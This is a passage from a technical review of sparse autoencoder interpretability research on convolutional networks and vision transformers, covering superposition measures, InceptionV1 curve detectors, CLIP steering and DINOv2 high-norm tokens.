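Splitting every latent in two doubles ψ even though the network has not changed, so we can't compare absolute values from differently trained dictionaries. Bereska and colleagues saw this effect in small networks with 64 hidden neurons. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, *F* levelled off as they enlarged the dictionary. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing up to the largest dictionary they tried, which was 16 times the width of the layer. With a penalty of 10, the autoencoder suppressed the features. They recommend comparing only networks that have been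 through exactly the same procedure.

A fair comparison between a layer of a convolutional network and a layer of a transformer would at least have to put their activations on the same scale, even if the settings are identical. Doubling all the activations in a layer quadruples the squared reconstruction error but only doubles the L1 penalty, so the same penalty constant has a weaker effect in a layer with larger activations.

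Adding the 100 rare latents in the table's last row barely changes *F*, because the measure is designed to give rare features little weight. But rare features are the ones that theory predicts will share dimensions, so a ψ below 1 doesn't rule out superposition among them.

### What the measure found

Bereska and colleagues first tested the measure on 100 toy models, each of which represented 20 known features with five neurons. Values from the autoencoders correlated at *r* = 0.94 with reference values from the models' own weights. This correlation is good evidence that the measure can rank toy models by superposition, but not that its absolute values are right. The toy features were also linear and independent, as the method assumes.

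The clearest negative result comes from transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. Some had weights compiled from a program, and others learned the task from scratch. Bereska and colleagues compressed the activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. In the reversal task, ψ rose from about 0.3 at the original 45 dimensions to about 1, at around 12 effective features. Further compression made the models fail instead of raising ψ above 1. The autoencoder had 100 latents, enough to allow a higher value.

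Bereska and colleagues think this is probably because these tasks need most of their features on every input, so the features are not sparse. If they are right, being a transformer is not enough to produce superposition, which fits the view that superposition depends on the features and their sparsity rather than on the architecture.

For Pythia-70M, an ordinary but very small language model, the measure gives values far above 1, but the published figures are inconsistent. The paper's text reports 21,000 active latents, equivalent to 5,600 effective features, in the feed-forward layer labelled "MLP 1", which is probably the second such layer because the paper numbers layers from 0. The caption of the accompanying plot gives 10,000 effective features, or 20 times the number of neurons, and the text also mentions the factor of 20. That factor matches the larger count, since the layer has 512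 output dimensions and 10,000 features come to 19.5 per dimension, while 5,600 come to 10.9. The paper does not explain the difference.

Another problem with calling these 512 coordinates neurons is that the autoencoder reads the layer's output to the residual stream, not its hidden units. Gurnee and colleagues put the model's total at about 12,000 neurons over six layers, or roughly 2,000 per layer. The two counts are about 2.8 and 5 times that per-layer number. These ratios are only a rough guide, because a dictionary trained on the hidden units might give a different *F*.

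All these ratios are above 1, which is some evidence for superposition in an early layer. Gurnee and colleagues also found the most superposition in early layers. But the convergence test for this model varied the number of text samples and not the size of the dictionary, which had 32,768 latents, so feature splitting could account for part of the excess over 1.

For convolutional networks, the paper reports only the change in *F* after adversarial training, not an absolute ψ. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand images altered to fool it. In small networks, including convolutional ones, *F* as much as doubled on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while later layers gained up to four times as many. Wider networks tended to gain more.

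These results suggest that the number of effective features depends on the task and the space available. They do not show whether any of the convolutional layers is in superposition, because a layer could double from 0.2 features per channel to 0.4 and still have less than one. So far, the measure has given a positive result for one language model but has not settled the question for convolutional networks.

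### Channels that are already readable

InceptionV1 has quite a few clean neurons, which would be hard to find if superposition were everywhere. They include its curve detectors, which together respond to curves at every angle. When Olah and colleagues rotated an image, one detector's response faded as the next one's rose.

High-low frequency detectors are a less obvious example. They respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Both these and curve detectors also appear in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet. Olah and colleagues did not rule out that these neurons occasionally respond to something else, and some curve detectors are mixed, such as a double-curve neuron that an autoencoder splits into separate features.

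*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* suggests that in brains, too, some prominent features reliably get neurons of their own. Its evidence is that certain kinds of visual cell, from cells in the primary visual cortex to face-selective ones, recur across individuals and species.

In ResNet50, Klindt and colleagues found that channels were more readable when their activity correlated less with the rest of the layer. They suggest that a neuron that is often active alone has to represent its inputs by itself. This is only a correlation in one layer, but it might help predict which channels are worth reading directly.

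Readable channels can coexist with superposition, because the toy model also gives the most important features their own dimensions and packs the rest into shared ones. Language models also seem to contain both neurons that represent a single feature and neurons that represent several. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers of Pythia that appear to respond only to French, to Go code, or to patent documents. Switching off the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. They warn that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron responds to only one feature, since it could also respond to another that appears only rarely in billions of tokens.

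Clean neurons appear at different depths in the two kinds of network. In InceptionV1 they are common in the early layers, and the known neurons that mix cars with cats or dogs come later. In Pythia the early layers look the most mixed, and the apparently clean neurons are mostly in the middle. Depth alone can't explain both patterns, but the number of features might. An early language layer has to recognise a vast number of rare word combinations, while an early vision layer may need only a modest set of edges, curves and textures. For text, one could test this by counting common word combinations without looking inside a model, but it is much less clear what to count in images.

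## What sparse autoencoders find in convolutional networks

InceptionV1 is a good network for testing sparse autoencoders outside language because researchers had already described many of its neurons by hand. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorts the early neurons into groups, including detectors for colour, boundaries, curves, spirals, eyes and very small heads. A dictionary trained on the same layers should recover the best-established groups, and ideally it would also explain the neurons that fit no group.

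### The first five layers

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained autoencoders on those five layers, using the L1 penalty familiar from language models. The activations came from ImageNet, the photo dataset InceptionV1 was trained on. Gorton sampled ten positions per image, with probability proportional to the strength of the activation, and trained on 5 billion vectors counting repeats, or about 500 passes over roughly ten million distinct vectors. The expansion factor was 2 in the first layer, 4 in the next two and 8 in the last two.

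One drawback of this sampling is that the dictionary learns less about weak activations. The penalty constant varied fifty-fold between layers. Since its effect depends on the scale of the activations, we can't tell from the settings alone whether the five dictionaries are equally sparse.

Gorton took two precautions that make the results easier to trust. Gorton looked at images from ten evenly spaced levels of a latent's activation, since the images that activate a latent most strongly can make it look cleaner than it is. Gorton also checked the software copy of InceptionV1 against the original, and fixed a normalisation step that significantly changed the network's behaviour before comparing latents with the neurons in the older work.

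The main result concerns curve detectors in mixed3b, the fifth layer. Gorton showed the network artificial curves of many orientations and radii and recorded how strongly each neuron and latent responded. Some latents closely matched known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations that had no dedicated neuron, filling several gaps in the family of curve detectors.

These curves are a better test than photographs because the experimenter knows exactly what is in each image. However, the gap-filling latents may not all be separate features. Two neurons tuned to neighbouring angles may both respond weakly to a curve in between, and a latent that sums their responses could detect that curve even if the network has no separate feature for it. If curves form a continuous family, there may be no fixed number of detectors to find.

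The dictionary also helped interpret neurons that were hard to understand. Neuron 44 in the second layer did not fit any of the groups in the older work. Gorton's autoencoder splits it into latents for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and a more complex kind of edge filter. One of these latents seems to detect little besides a single brightness gradient. In mixed3b, neuron 376 responds to boundaries, and more strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder separates it into a general boundary detector and a fur boundary detector at the same orientation.

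Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations, and earlier researchers suspected that it was polysemantic. The dictionary splits it mainly into three latents, one for each curve and a third that still responds to both. Gorton suspected that the third latent was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more dictionaries with higher L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell, while those of the two single-curve latents rose.

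This supports Gorton's suspicion, though the evidence comes from only one neuron in three dictionaries. A higher penalty tends to shrink all activations, so shrinkage can't explain why two of the three grew. The penalty also favours merging features that occur together, because one active latent incurs a smaller penalty than two. If the two curves often appeared at the same position, we would expect the merged latent's activation to grow under a higher penalty, but it shrank.

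The paper gives examples but no systematic score. It does not report how many latents are readable, how many are active at once, or how well they reconstruct the layer. It also includes no control that repeats the analysis on an untrained network or on random directions. The curve experiment would be especially suitable for such a control, since one could count how many random combinations of mixed3b neurons also fill a gap.

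### Features that cross branches

After its first three layers, InceptionV1 is branched. Each layer applies filters of several sizes in parallel and then joins their channels into one vector. To save computation, Gorton first trained sparse autoencoders on single branches, the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, where earlier work had located most of the curve detectors. Gorton assumed that a feature would be in the branch with the smallest filter that could capture it.

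This turned out to be mostly wrong, as Gorton explains in an appendix added after publication. Gorton used a new dictionary that covered all branches of mixed3b at once, and calculated how much of each latent's positive weight fell on the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated latent had about 80% of its weight there, and some had almost none. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated. In preliminary runs on later layers, mixed4e looked similar to mixed3b, while most latents in mixed5b were more spread out.

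The single-branch dictionaries must have missed features that only show up across branches, though the correction does not invalidate the latents they did find. Gorton calls this cross-branch superposition, but features being spread across branches is not enough to show superposition, since a rotated layer would also spread them.

### Later layers of InceptionV1

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, took the correction into account and trained on whole layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e in the middle of the network. "K-sparse autoencoder" is another name for the TopK design. Bozoukov allowed 32 active latents, used an expansion factor of 16 and trained each dictionary on about a billion vectors. To avoid dead latents, Bozoukov used the transpose of the encoder as the decoder.

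Gorton's sampling could select weak positions, but these dictionaries were trained on only the ten strongest vectors from each image. They may therefore describe animals much better than grass or sky.

The latents that rely on the 5×5 branches progress roughly from shapes to kinds of animal. In mixed4a they respond to complex geometric shapes, and in mixed4b to animals that face a particular way or stand on one side of the picture. In mixed4c they respond to a mixture of poses and general animal features, and in mixed4d and mixed4e they tend to respond to particular kinds of animal, including types of dog. Colour latents in mixed4d rely more on the 1×1 branch.

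Bozoukov concludes that branches of the same size specialise in similar things across layers, though some of the latents are only weakly specialised. Most animal-part latents in mixed4d have only 40–60% of their weight on the 5×5 branch, and one latent in mixed4c counts as specialised at around 40%. The paper does not list every latent, so it is hard to know how typical its examples are.

Bozoukov also traced a circuit through three layers. Two latents in mixed4b, for animals facing left and right, lead to an animal latent in mixed4c, which leads to latents for white fur and dog legs in mixed4d. To find each link, Bozoukov deleted the activation vector that best matched a latent, found the vector in the next layer that changed most, and looked for the latent closest to it. But deleting a whole vector removes everything at that position, including the contributions of up to 31 other active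 latents. The links show that information flows between these positions, but are only weak evidence that one latent causes another.

Gorton also explored mixed5b, near the network's output. According to Bozoukov, this work extracted interpretable features from polysemantic neurons there and found a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b. The examples from InceptionV1 now range from its first layer almost to its last, but nearly all of them come from two researchers, who chose which examples to show.

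### Grouping latents by symmetry

A standard dictionary lists curve detectors for different angles as separate latents, without showing that they are closely related. Gorton (*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, 2024) tried to find such families of features automatically. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several sets of activations at once, usually from different layers or models. A group crosscoder instead uses activations from rotated and mirrored copies of the same image.

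Gorton applied this to mixed3b with 32 versions of each image: 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, and a mirrored copy of each. The encoder receives only the activation vector at one position in the original image, and the decoder predicts the vector at the corresponding position in all 32 versions. Each latent therefore has 32 blocks of decoder weights, which describe how the network's response changes as the image is rotated or mirrored.

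Suppose one latent detects curves that open upwards and another detects curves that open to the right. A quarter turn converts one kind of curve into the other, so the two latents should have nearly the same blocks in a shifted order. With 16 rotations, a quarter turn is a shift of four places. To compare latents *i* and *j*, Gorton tries every such reordering *g* and keeps the best match:

*S*ᵢⱼ = max over *g* of cos(*f*ᵢ, *g*(*f*ⱼ))

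Here *f*ᵢ and *f*ⱼ are the latents' full lists of decoder weights, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. Two latents that differ only by a rotation or reflection get a score close to 1.

When Gorton plotted the latents by this measure, they formed clusters that largely matched families proposed in the older work on neurons. One cluster contained divots and corners, arranged from angular to curved. A standard autoencoder trained on the same layer also showed structure within families, such as the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were less distinct.

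This comparison favours the group crosscoder because the plots use different measures of similarity. The plot for the standard autoencoder uses ordinary cosine similarity, which cannot detect that two latents are rotated copies of each other. The clearer clusters might come more from the measure than from the new training method. Gorton describes how to test this by recording a standard latent's activations on all the transformed images and reordering those instead. The paper reports no results from that approach, which takes more work to analyse.

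The blocks also show the rotational symmetry of a single latent. Curve latents match themselves only after a full turn, while a line latent matches itself after half a turn, as a line does. This helps check the labels, because a latent mistaken for a line detector would probably not match itself after half a turn.

Group crosscoders use the fact that images can be rotated, for example by 22.5 degrees, an operation with no obvious equivalent in text. But they do little to support the view that image networks need a different method, because the standard autoencoder had already found the curve detectors. The crosscoder adds a way to organise them.

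### ResNet and ConvNeXt

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and newer convolutional networks may give different results. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studied ConvNeXt-Tiny, fine-tuned to recognise 70 families of aircraft. The dictionary had 8,192 latents for the 768 channels of the last stage. It explained 99.8% of the variance on test images, but Sharma does not report L0. With so many latents, a weak sparsity penalty could give the same figure by leaving hundreds of them active.

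Sharma picked eight readable latents for closer study. They responded mainly to parts such as landing gear, fuselage windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. None responded to only one part. The landing-gear latents, for example, also responded to nearby engines or the lower fuselage. Three of the eight had top examples from a single aircraft family, so each might represent a part, the family, or the part as it looks on that family.

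When Sharma blurred the area around a latent's strongest position, the network's prediction changed for 22% of images, compared with 4.5% for a random area of the same size. Setting the latent to zero at every position never changed a prediction, and it lowered the correct class's score by an average of 0.098, compared with 4.5 for the blur. The latents evidently locate parts of the image that matter, but many other methods might too, including using a single channel. The blur also removes all the evidence in up to nine of the 49 positions, while zeroing removes only one latent out of thousands.

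Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, got much larger effects. Flovik applied one procedure to the convolutional ResNet-18 and to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, after fine-tuning both on Imagenette, a simple dataset with ten classes. The autoencoder reads one vector per image: the average over all positions for ResNet-18 and the CLS token for the transformer. The penalty constant was ten times higher for the transformer. Flovik then looked for the latent most strongly associated with each class and used it to edit the network's final layer:

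*w*′ᵢⱼ = *w*ᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|*c*ⱼ|)

Here, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight from coordinate *j* to class *i*, *c*ⱼ is the size of the latent's direction along that coordinate, and α sets the strength of the edit. The coordinates that contribute most to the latent lose the most weight. A large enough α removes them completely.

Suppressing the "church" latent reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero in both networks, with little effect on the other nine classes. In ResNet-18, Flovik also found a latent for tower-like shapes, which responded to churches and old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, perhaps because churches have other recognisable features, such as steeples and stained glass.

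Flovik's results are compatible with Sharma's. Sharma only sets one latent to zero, whereas Flovik can increase α until the network fails on that class, which may remove much more than the latent contributed. Flovik's networks also had only ten classes to distinguish, and Flovik made the edit immediately before the output.

SALVE is less informative about superposition because its encoder is linear. Without a ReLU, an encoder that reads a 512-dimensional vector can produce at most 512 independent outputs, however many latents it has. So it can't separate more features than the layer has dimensions, and doing that is the main reason to use a sparse autoencoder. The formula also scales whole coordinates, which would damage other classes if they relied on the same coordinates. It mostly didn't damage them, which suggests that 512 dimensions are ample for ten classes.

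Flovik's test on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, fits this explanation. Latents in ResNet-18 overlapped more between classes, and strong edits affected other classes more. One latent, for example, responded to babies, boys and girls. Flovik attributes the overlap to the autoencoder's simplicity and the greater variety of the images. Crowding in the network itself might also contribute, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

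Two of Flovik's controls are more informative than the edits. ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, suppressed classes in ResNet-18 about as well as the dictionary-based edits did, so successful suppression is weak evidence that the latents are right. Ten autoencoders trained with different seeds learned different latents, yet suppressing the dominant latent had almost the same effect each time, so the network itself seems to determine which classes are fragile.

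In the broadest comparison, *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries on ResNet50, ConvNeXt and three vision transformers. On ConvNeXt and the transformers, sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations better than older dictionary methods at the same sparsity. Fel and colleagues also checked whether the dictionaries contained the directions that a classifier's final layer uses. For each class, they found the dictionary direction most similar to the classifier's weights, then averaged the similarity over all classes, with 1 being a perfect match. The archetypal dictionaries in the table use the relaxed version of the method, which lets directions deviate slightly from weighted averages of real activations.

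| Network | TopK, 512 latents | TopK, 32,000 latents | Archetypal, 512 latents | Archetypal, 32,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ViT | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The standard TopK autoencoder did poorly on all three networks. A larger dictionary helped on the transformer and somewhat on ResNet50, but not on ConvNeXt. The two convolutional networks differ from each other at least as much as either differs from the transformer, so these scores are only weak evidence that convolution makes the method harder to apply.

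The archetypal design did much better with large dictionaries. I would be cautious about taking this as evidence that image networks need an adapted method, because a class may not be a single feature. If a network recognises a bus by combining wheels, windows and a long box shape, a dictionary could contain all of these and still score badly. But averages of real activations may resemble whole classes simply because images of the same class have similar activations late in the network.

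Another of their tests avoids this problem by using collages of four objects from a known set. The dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are kinds of object, and the test measures whether each kind gets a latent that signals its presence. On ResNet50, TopK reached an accuracy of 82% and the archetypal design 96%. Independent component analysis, a much older method, reached 84%. The results for the transformers were similar, so the weakness of the standard autoencoder is not specific to convolutional networks here either. However, the test used only 9 to 20 kinds of object, so it provides little evidence about layers that hold more features than dimensions.

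### How thin the evidence is

Research on transformers is far more extensive. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) gives an idea of the imbalance.

The paper cites three studies of sparse autoencoders on language models but only one, Gorton's, on convolutional networks. It builds sparsity into a convolutional network from the start instead of applying an autoencoder to a trained one, partly because a two-layer autoencoder may be too simple to untangle a trained network's activations.

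Researchers have also studied vision transformers more systematically than convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained dictionaries on every layer of three vision transformers. Studies of convolutional networks other than InceptionV1 each examine a single late layer or the vector just before the output, where features are likely to resemble the classes.

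The convolutional dictionaries are also much smaller. The largest in these studies have about 32,000 latents, compared with 34 million in the largest that Templeton and colleagues trained. A small image classifier may well need fewer, but these studies don't show how many would be enough. Flovik compares convolutional networks with vision transformers under similar procedures, as do Fel and colleagues, but none of the convolutional studies includes a language model. The comparison with text therefore rests on experiments that differ in the network, the layer, the training data and usually the autoencoder.

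## How the language recipe changes in vision transformers

InceptionV1 differs from a language model in both its input (images instead of text) and its architecture (convolution instead of a transformer). Vision transformers help separate the effects of these two differences because they take image patches as input but keep a language model's residual stream, attention and feed-forward layers. If a training choice works on a language model but fails on a vision transformer, convolution can't be the reason.

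Vision transformers don't match language models exactly. In *Prisma*, a paper on an open toolkit for interpreting vision models, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out that text tokens come from a fixed vocabulary while image patches vary continuously. Vision models also learn from captions or unlabelled images instead of predicting the next token.

This difference in training may matter as much as the input. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a CLIP latent that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest latent in DINOv2 also fired on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photos that activated it most showed lamps. They attribute the difference to CLIP's training on captions. Comparing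 one dictionary per network gives only weak evidence that DINOv2 lacks the feature, but results from CLIP may still partly reflect its training on language.

### The recipe for text

Dictionaries for language models usually treat each text token as a separate example. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents per token on average. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. Gemma Scope, an open collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, covers every layer.

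Dictionaries for smaller models are sparser. For GPT-2 Small, *Prisma* cites an L0 of 12 to 74 and gives 32 to 256 as the best range of *k* for TopK.

Vision researchers have mostly copied this recipe at a smaller scale. Joseph and colleagues trained dictionaries of 49,152 latents, an expansion factor of 64, for every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, which cuts images into patches 32 pixels wide. They made one pass over ImageNet and guarded against dead latents much as Gao and colleagues did. They used both the L1 penalty and TopK, and none of these choices is specific to images.

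### Which tokens, which layers and how much data

With images, researchers must choose whether to train a dictionary on patch tokens or the CLS token. The CLS token starts as the same learned vector for every image and collects information through attention, so in early layers there is little for a dictionary to describe. In the Prisma TopK dictionaries for CLIP's CLS token, fewer than 7% of latents were alive in layers 1 to 4 (counting from 0), compared with more than 93% from layer 8 onwards. Dead latents in an early-layer CLS dictionary therefore don't necessarily indicate bad training.

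Prisma also reports the opposite trend for patches, with fewer live latents in deep layers as information moves to the CLS token, though the evidence for this is weaker. The share of live latents fell from 100% in layer 7 to 56% in layer 11, but it was only 45% in layer 1. The penalty constant also varied between layers by a factor of up to 100 million, which makes the layers hard to compare.

The choice of token also determines how much data is available. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, and CLIP ViT-B/32 turns each into 49 patch tokens and one CLS token. One pass gives about 60 million vectors, or 1,200 per latent in a dictionary of 49,152. This is about half the 2,500 tokens per latent for GPT-4, although neighbouring patches often look alike, so they add less information. CLS tokens alone give only about 24 vectors per latent.

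Stevens and colleagues used only patches, which also lets them locate a feature within the image. They used 100 million patches for 24,576 latents. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used only CLS tokens from the transformers they studied and made three passes over ImageNet.

Both groups took their main results from layers at or near the output. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* instead pooled all token types and covered every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Deeper layers, except for the last two, generally needed more latents or a higher L0 to keep unexplained variance below 15%. The formula that Gao and colleagues used to predict a language dictionary's error from its size and *k* also fitted these networks, explaining at least 99% of the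 variation in error. The formula has six adjustable constants, so a good fit isn't very surprising, but the fit does suggest that the same trade-offs apply.

Cutting an image into patches affects what latents in the early layers detect. One latent in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies within a single patch, whereas a convolutional filter is less sensitive to where the corner falls. The study therefore displays the most active patches as well as whole images, much as language researchers display the most active tokens.

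### How sparse images are

Joseph and colleagues found a higher L0 for CLIP patches than for GPT-2 tokens, which is the main evidence that images need denser dictionaries. They describe it as 3 to 14 times higher, but the L0 ranges they report imply 6 to 35 times.

The Prisma tables allow a closer look by layer and token type. These dictionaries all have the same L1 penalty and explain about 98% of the variance:

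| Layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 | L0, average over all tokens | L0, CLS token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,111 | 40 |
| 3 | 2,054 | 78 |
| 6 | 1,718 | 321 |
| 9 | 1,534 | 1,053 |
| 11 | 1,405 | 1,189 |

The CLS token's number of active features starts within GPT-2's range and grows about thirtyfold, which fits the idea that the token gradually gathers a description of the whole image. But the counts for all tokens are hard to accept as sparse codes because they all exceed the layer's 768 dimensions.

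The penalty explains much of this. Joseph and colleagues varied it for the feed-forward output of layer 0:

| L1 penalty constant | L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 57 | 89% |
| 0.00008 | 85 | 91% |
| 0.00005 | 160 | 94% |
| 0.00001 | 598 | 99% |

Ten times as many latents explained less than ten percentage points more variance. With the strongest penalty, L0 fell within the range for GPT-2, but later layers were less sparse under the same penalty. In layer 3, 417 latents were active and explained only 78% of the variance.

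The autoencoder's design also affects how many latents are active. For CLIP's CLS token at layer 11, an L1 dictionary in Prisma activated 386 latents and explained 65% of the variance, while a TopK dictionary of the same size activated 64 and explained 84%. Since the network, layer and token are the same, the density of images can't explain the extra 322 latents. Joseph and colleagues' TopK dictionaries for all tokens, with 64 active latents per token, explained 68–83% of the variance in layers 1 to 11. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries look no sparser than these, though its residual stream is a different size and its reported number of active latents is only an upper limit.

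Prisma offers several possible explanations without choosing one. Its TopK dictionaries still had polysemantic latents at *k* = 64 and 128, so images may need a higher *k*. It also suggests that visual information is denser, that current training methods suit text better, or that patches are large. CLIP ViT-B/32 represents an image with 50 tokens, while GPT-2 can process 1,024 at once. At 500 active latents per token, an image uses about 25,000 in total. A full GPT-2 context, at 12 to 74 per token, uses about 12,000 to 76,000.

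I find the patch-size explanation plausible, since a patch 32 pixels wide can contain more than a piece of a word does. If it is right, L0 should fall as patches get smaller. One could test this by training the same dictionaries on CLIP ViT-B/16, which has four times as many patches. Joseph and colleagues also found a higher L0 for patches near the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put their subject. This suggests that L0 partly follows how much there is to describe in a patch.

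### Steering and editing

A dictionary might be useful even if it isn't very sparse. Prisma mentions that a dictionary for the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator, could be used to steer the generated images even with 122,631 active latents per CLS token.

Joseph and colleagues tested steering in CLIP by setting one latent to a high value on every patch. CLIP then assigned a probability to each of 5,000 words, and they measured how much these probabilities changed:

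*S* = average over images of Σᵥ (*p̃*ᵥ − *p*ᵥ)²

Here *p*ᵥ and *p̃*ᵥ are the probabilities of word *v* before and after steering. If nearly all the probability moves to one new word, *S* is close to 1. If it spreads evenly over ten new words, *S* is about 0.1, the threshold they used for calling a latent steerable.

In layer 11, 1,322 of the 12,000 latents tested passed, or 11%. Typically, 10–15% passed in the deeper layers. About 100 of the layer 11 latents moved all the probability to a single concept, such as "dragon". A meaningful latent can still fail, because the vocabulary may lack the right word for it. One latent promoted "sand", "desert" and "beach" without concentrating the probability on any one of them.

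Individual coordinates of the residual stream were steerable about as often as the latents. Joseph and colleagues emphasise that the latents reached about 550 of the 5,000 concepts, while the coordinates reached about 50. But they sampled a quarter of each, or about 12,000 latents and only 192 coordinates, which works out to one concept for every 22 latents and one for every four coordinates. The dictionary's advantage may come mostly from having more directions to try. A comparison with 12,000 random directions would show how much of it comes from training.

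They also suppressed latents to correct CLIP's mistakes. In the CelebA portraits, hair colour can mislead CLIP about a person's gender. Suppressing latents for blond hair raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 77.8% to 81.1%. The published accuracies differ by multiples of about 0.56 points, which suggests a group of 180 people, so the gain is probably six more people classified correctly. Accuracy on this group rose to 86.7% when they allowed accuracy on other groups to fall by up to four points. For birds photographed against misleading backgrounds, accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 24.6% on the stricter test.

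The method worked better against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture to fool CLIP. Suppressing 495 latents, about 1% of the dictionary, raised accuracy on three test sets from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 percentage points. Together, these latents must carry much of the information about written words, but they are not a single clean feature.

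Stevens and colleagues made more targeted edits. They encoded a patch, changed one latent, decoded the result and added back whatever the dictionary had failed to reconstruct. This last step ensured that any effect came from the edit rather than reconstruction error. When they suppressed a "blue feathers" latent in a picture of a blue jay, a bird classifier built on CLIP changed its prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a latent for yellow feathers changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird.

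They also built a classifier on DINOv2 that labels each patch of a scene. Suppressing a "sand" latent on every patch changed the labels of sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels mostly unchanged. Suppressing a "car" latent also removed the label from a van, so the latent's name was a little too narrow.

The edits are persuasive as examples because the new labels make sense. But Stevens and colleagues chose the latents and the training settings by inspection, and they don't report how often such edits fail. Their interface can also push a latent in either direction, so "suppressing" a latent may mean more than setting it to zero. That might help explain why they got clear changes while Sharma got none by only zeroing latents in ConvNeXt.

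Olson and colleagues extended steering to Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. However, they trained the dictionary on the model's text encoder, so it is a language dictionary, even though its effects appear in images. Steered images matched a prompt naming the added attribute slightly better than they matched the original prompt, with similarities of 0.228 and 0.216. Unsteered images had scored 0.264 with the original prompt, so steering also moved the images away from the rest of the request. For their third kind of model, LLaVA, which answers questions about images, they give only qualitative examples of latents shared by images and text.

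### Reconstructions that improve the network

Prisma found several cases where replacing an activation with an imperfect reconstruction lowered a network's loss, although it would normally be expected to raise it. In layer 11 of CLIP, replacing the CLS vector with a TopK reconstruction lowered the loss on ImageNet from 6.7622 to 6.7578. In DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2, the largest improvement was in layer 7, where the loss fell from 1.8854 to 1.8694.

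The improvement in CLIP is tiny. Setting the layer to zero gave a loss of 6.9086, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. That is about 0.146 above the normal loss, and the improvement is 3% of this gap. CLIP recognises ImageNet classes much better than chance, so its normal loss is probably this close to guessing because of how Prisma scaled its scores. The result also depends on the dictionary, since an L1 version in the same layer raised the loss to 6.7853.

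Prisma suggests that the reconstruction removes noise. Another possibility is that a dictionary trained on ImageNet adapts a general-purpose network to ImageNet. Olson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained simple classifiers on either the original vectors or the latents:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy, original vectors | ImageNet accuracy, latents |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2% | 83.8% |
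| CLIP | 79.7% | 81.9% |
| ResNet (convolutional) | 80.1% | 78.3% |

Only the ResNet got worse, and it had trained solely on ImageNet, so it had little left to adapt. DINO fits this explanation less well, since it had also trained on ImageNet images, though without labels. Having more inputs doesn't seem to explain the gains, because dictionaries trained without a sparsity penalty performed about as well as the original vectors.

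Olson and colleagues conclude that latents help with unfamiliar images, but their results are mixed. On four altered versions of ImageNet, the latents improved five of the eight scores for DINOv2 and CLIP. They lowered all four scores for the ResNet, and lowered DINOv2's accuracy on artistic renditions from 75% to 66%.

In a separate experiment, Olson and colleagues looked for latents that respond to all the ImageNet classes in some broader category, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and to no others. Across the 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 latents met a nearly perfect standard. As a control, they tested the same number of random directions, and only six met it. Training clearly contributed something, though only 0.1% of the latents succeeded.

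### High-norm patches and registers

Some patch tokens need separate treatment because their activation vectors are unusually long. In DINOv2, these make up about 2% of patches and occur mostly in plain background areas. Researchers suspect that the network reuses them to store information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues proposed adding register tokens, which don't correspond to any part of the image, to give the network somewhere else to store this information.

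A few high-norm patches can dominate the training loss because long vectors tend to produce large squared errors. Stevens and colleagues avoid this by scaling every vector to length 1, which also discards any information in its length. The residual replacement study includes register tokens along with the other tokens.

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate dictionaries for the two kinds of token at layer 8 of DINOv2-small. All their dictionaries allowed six active latents. They concluded from automatic descriptions of the most active patches that register latents represent objects and other high-level concepts, while high-norm latents represent background and texture.

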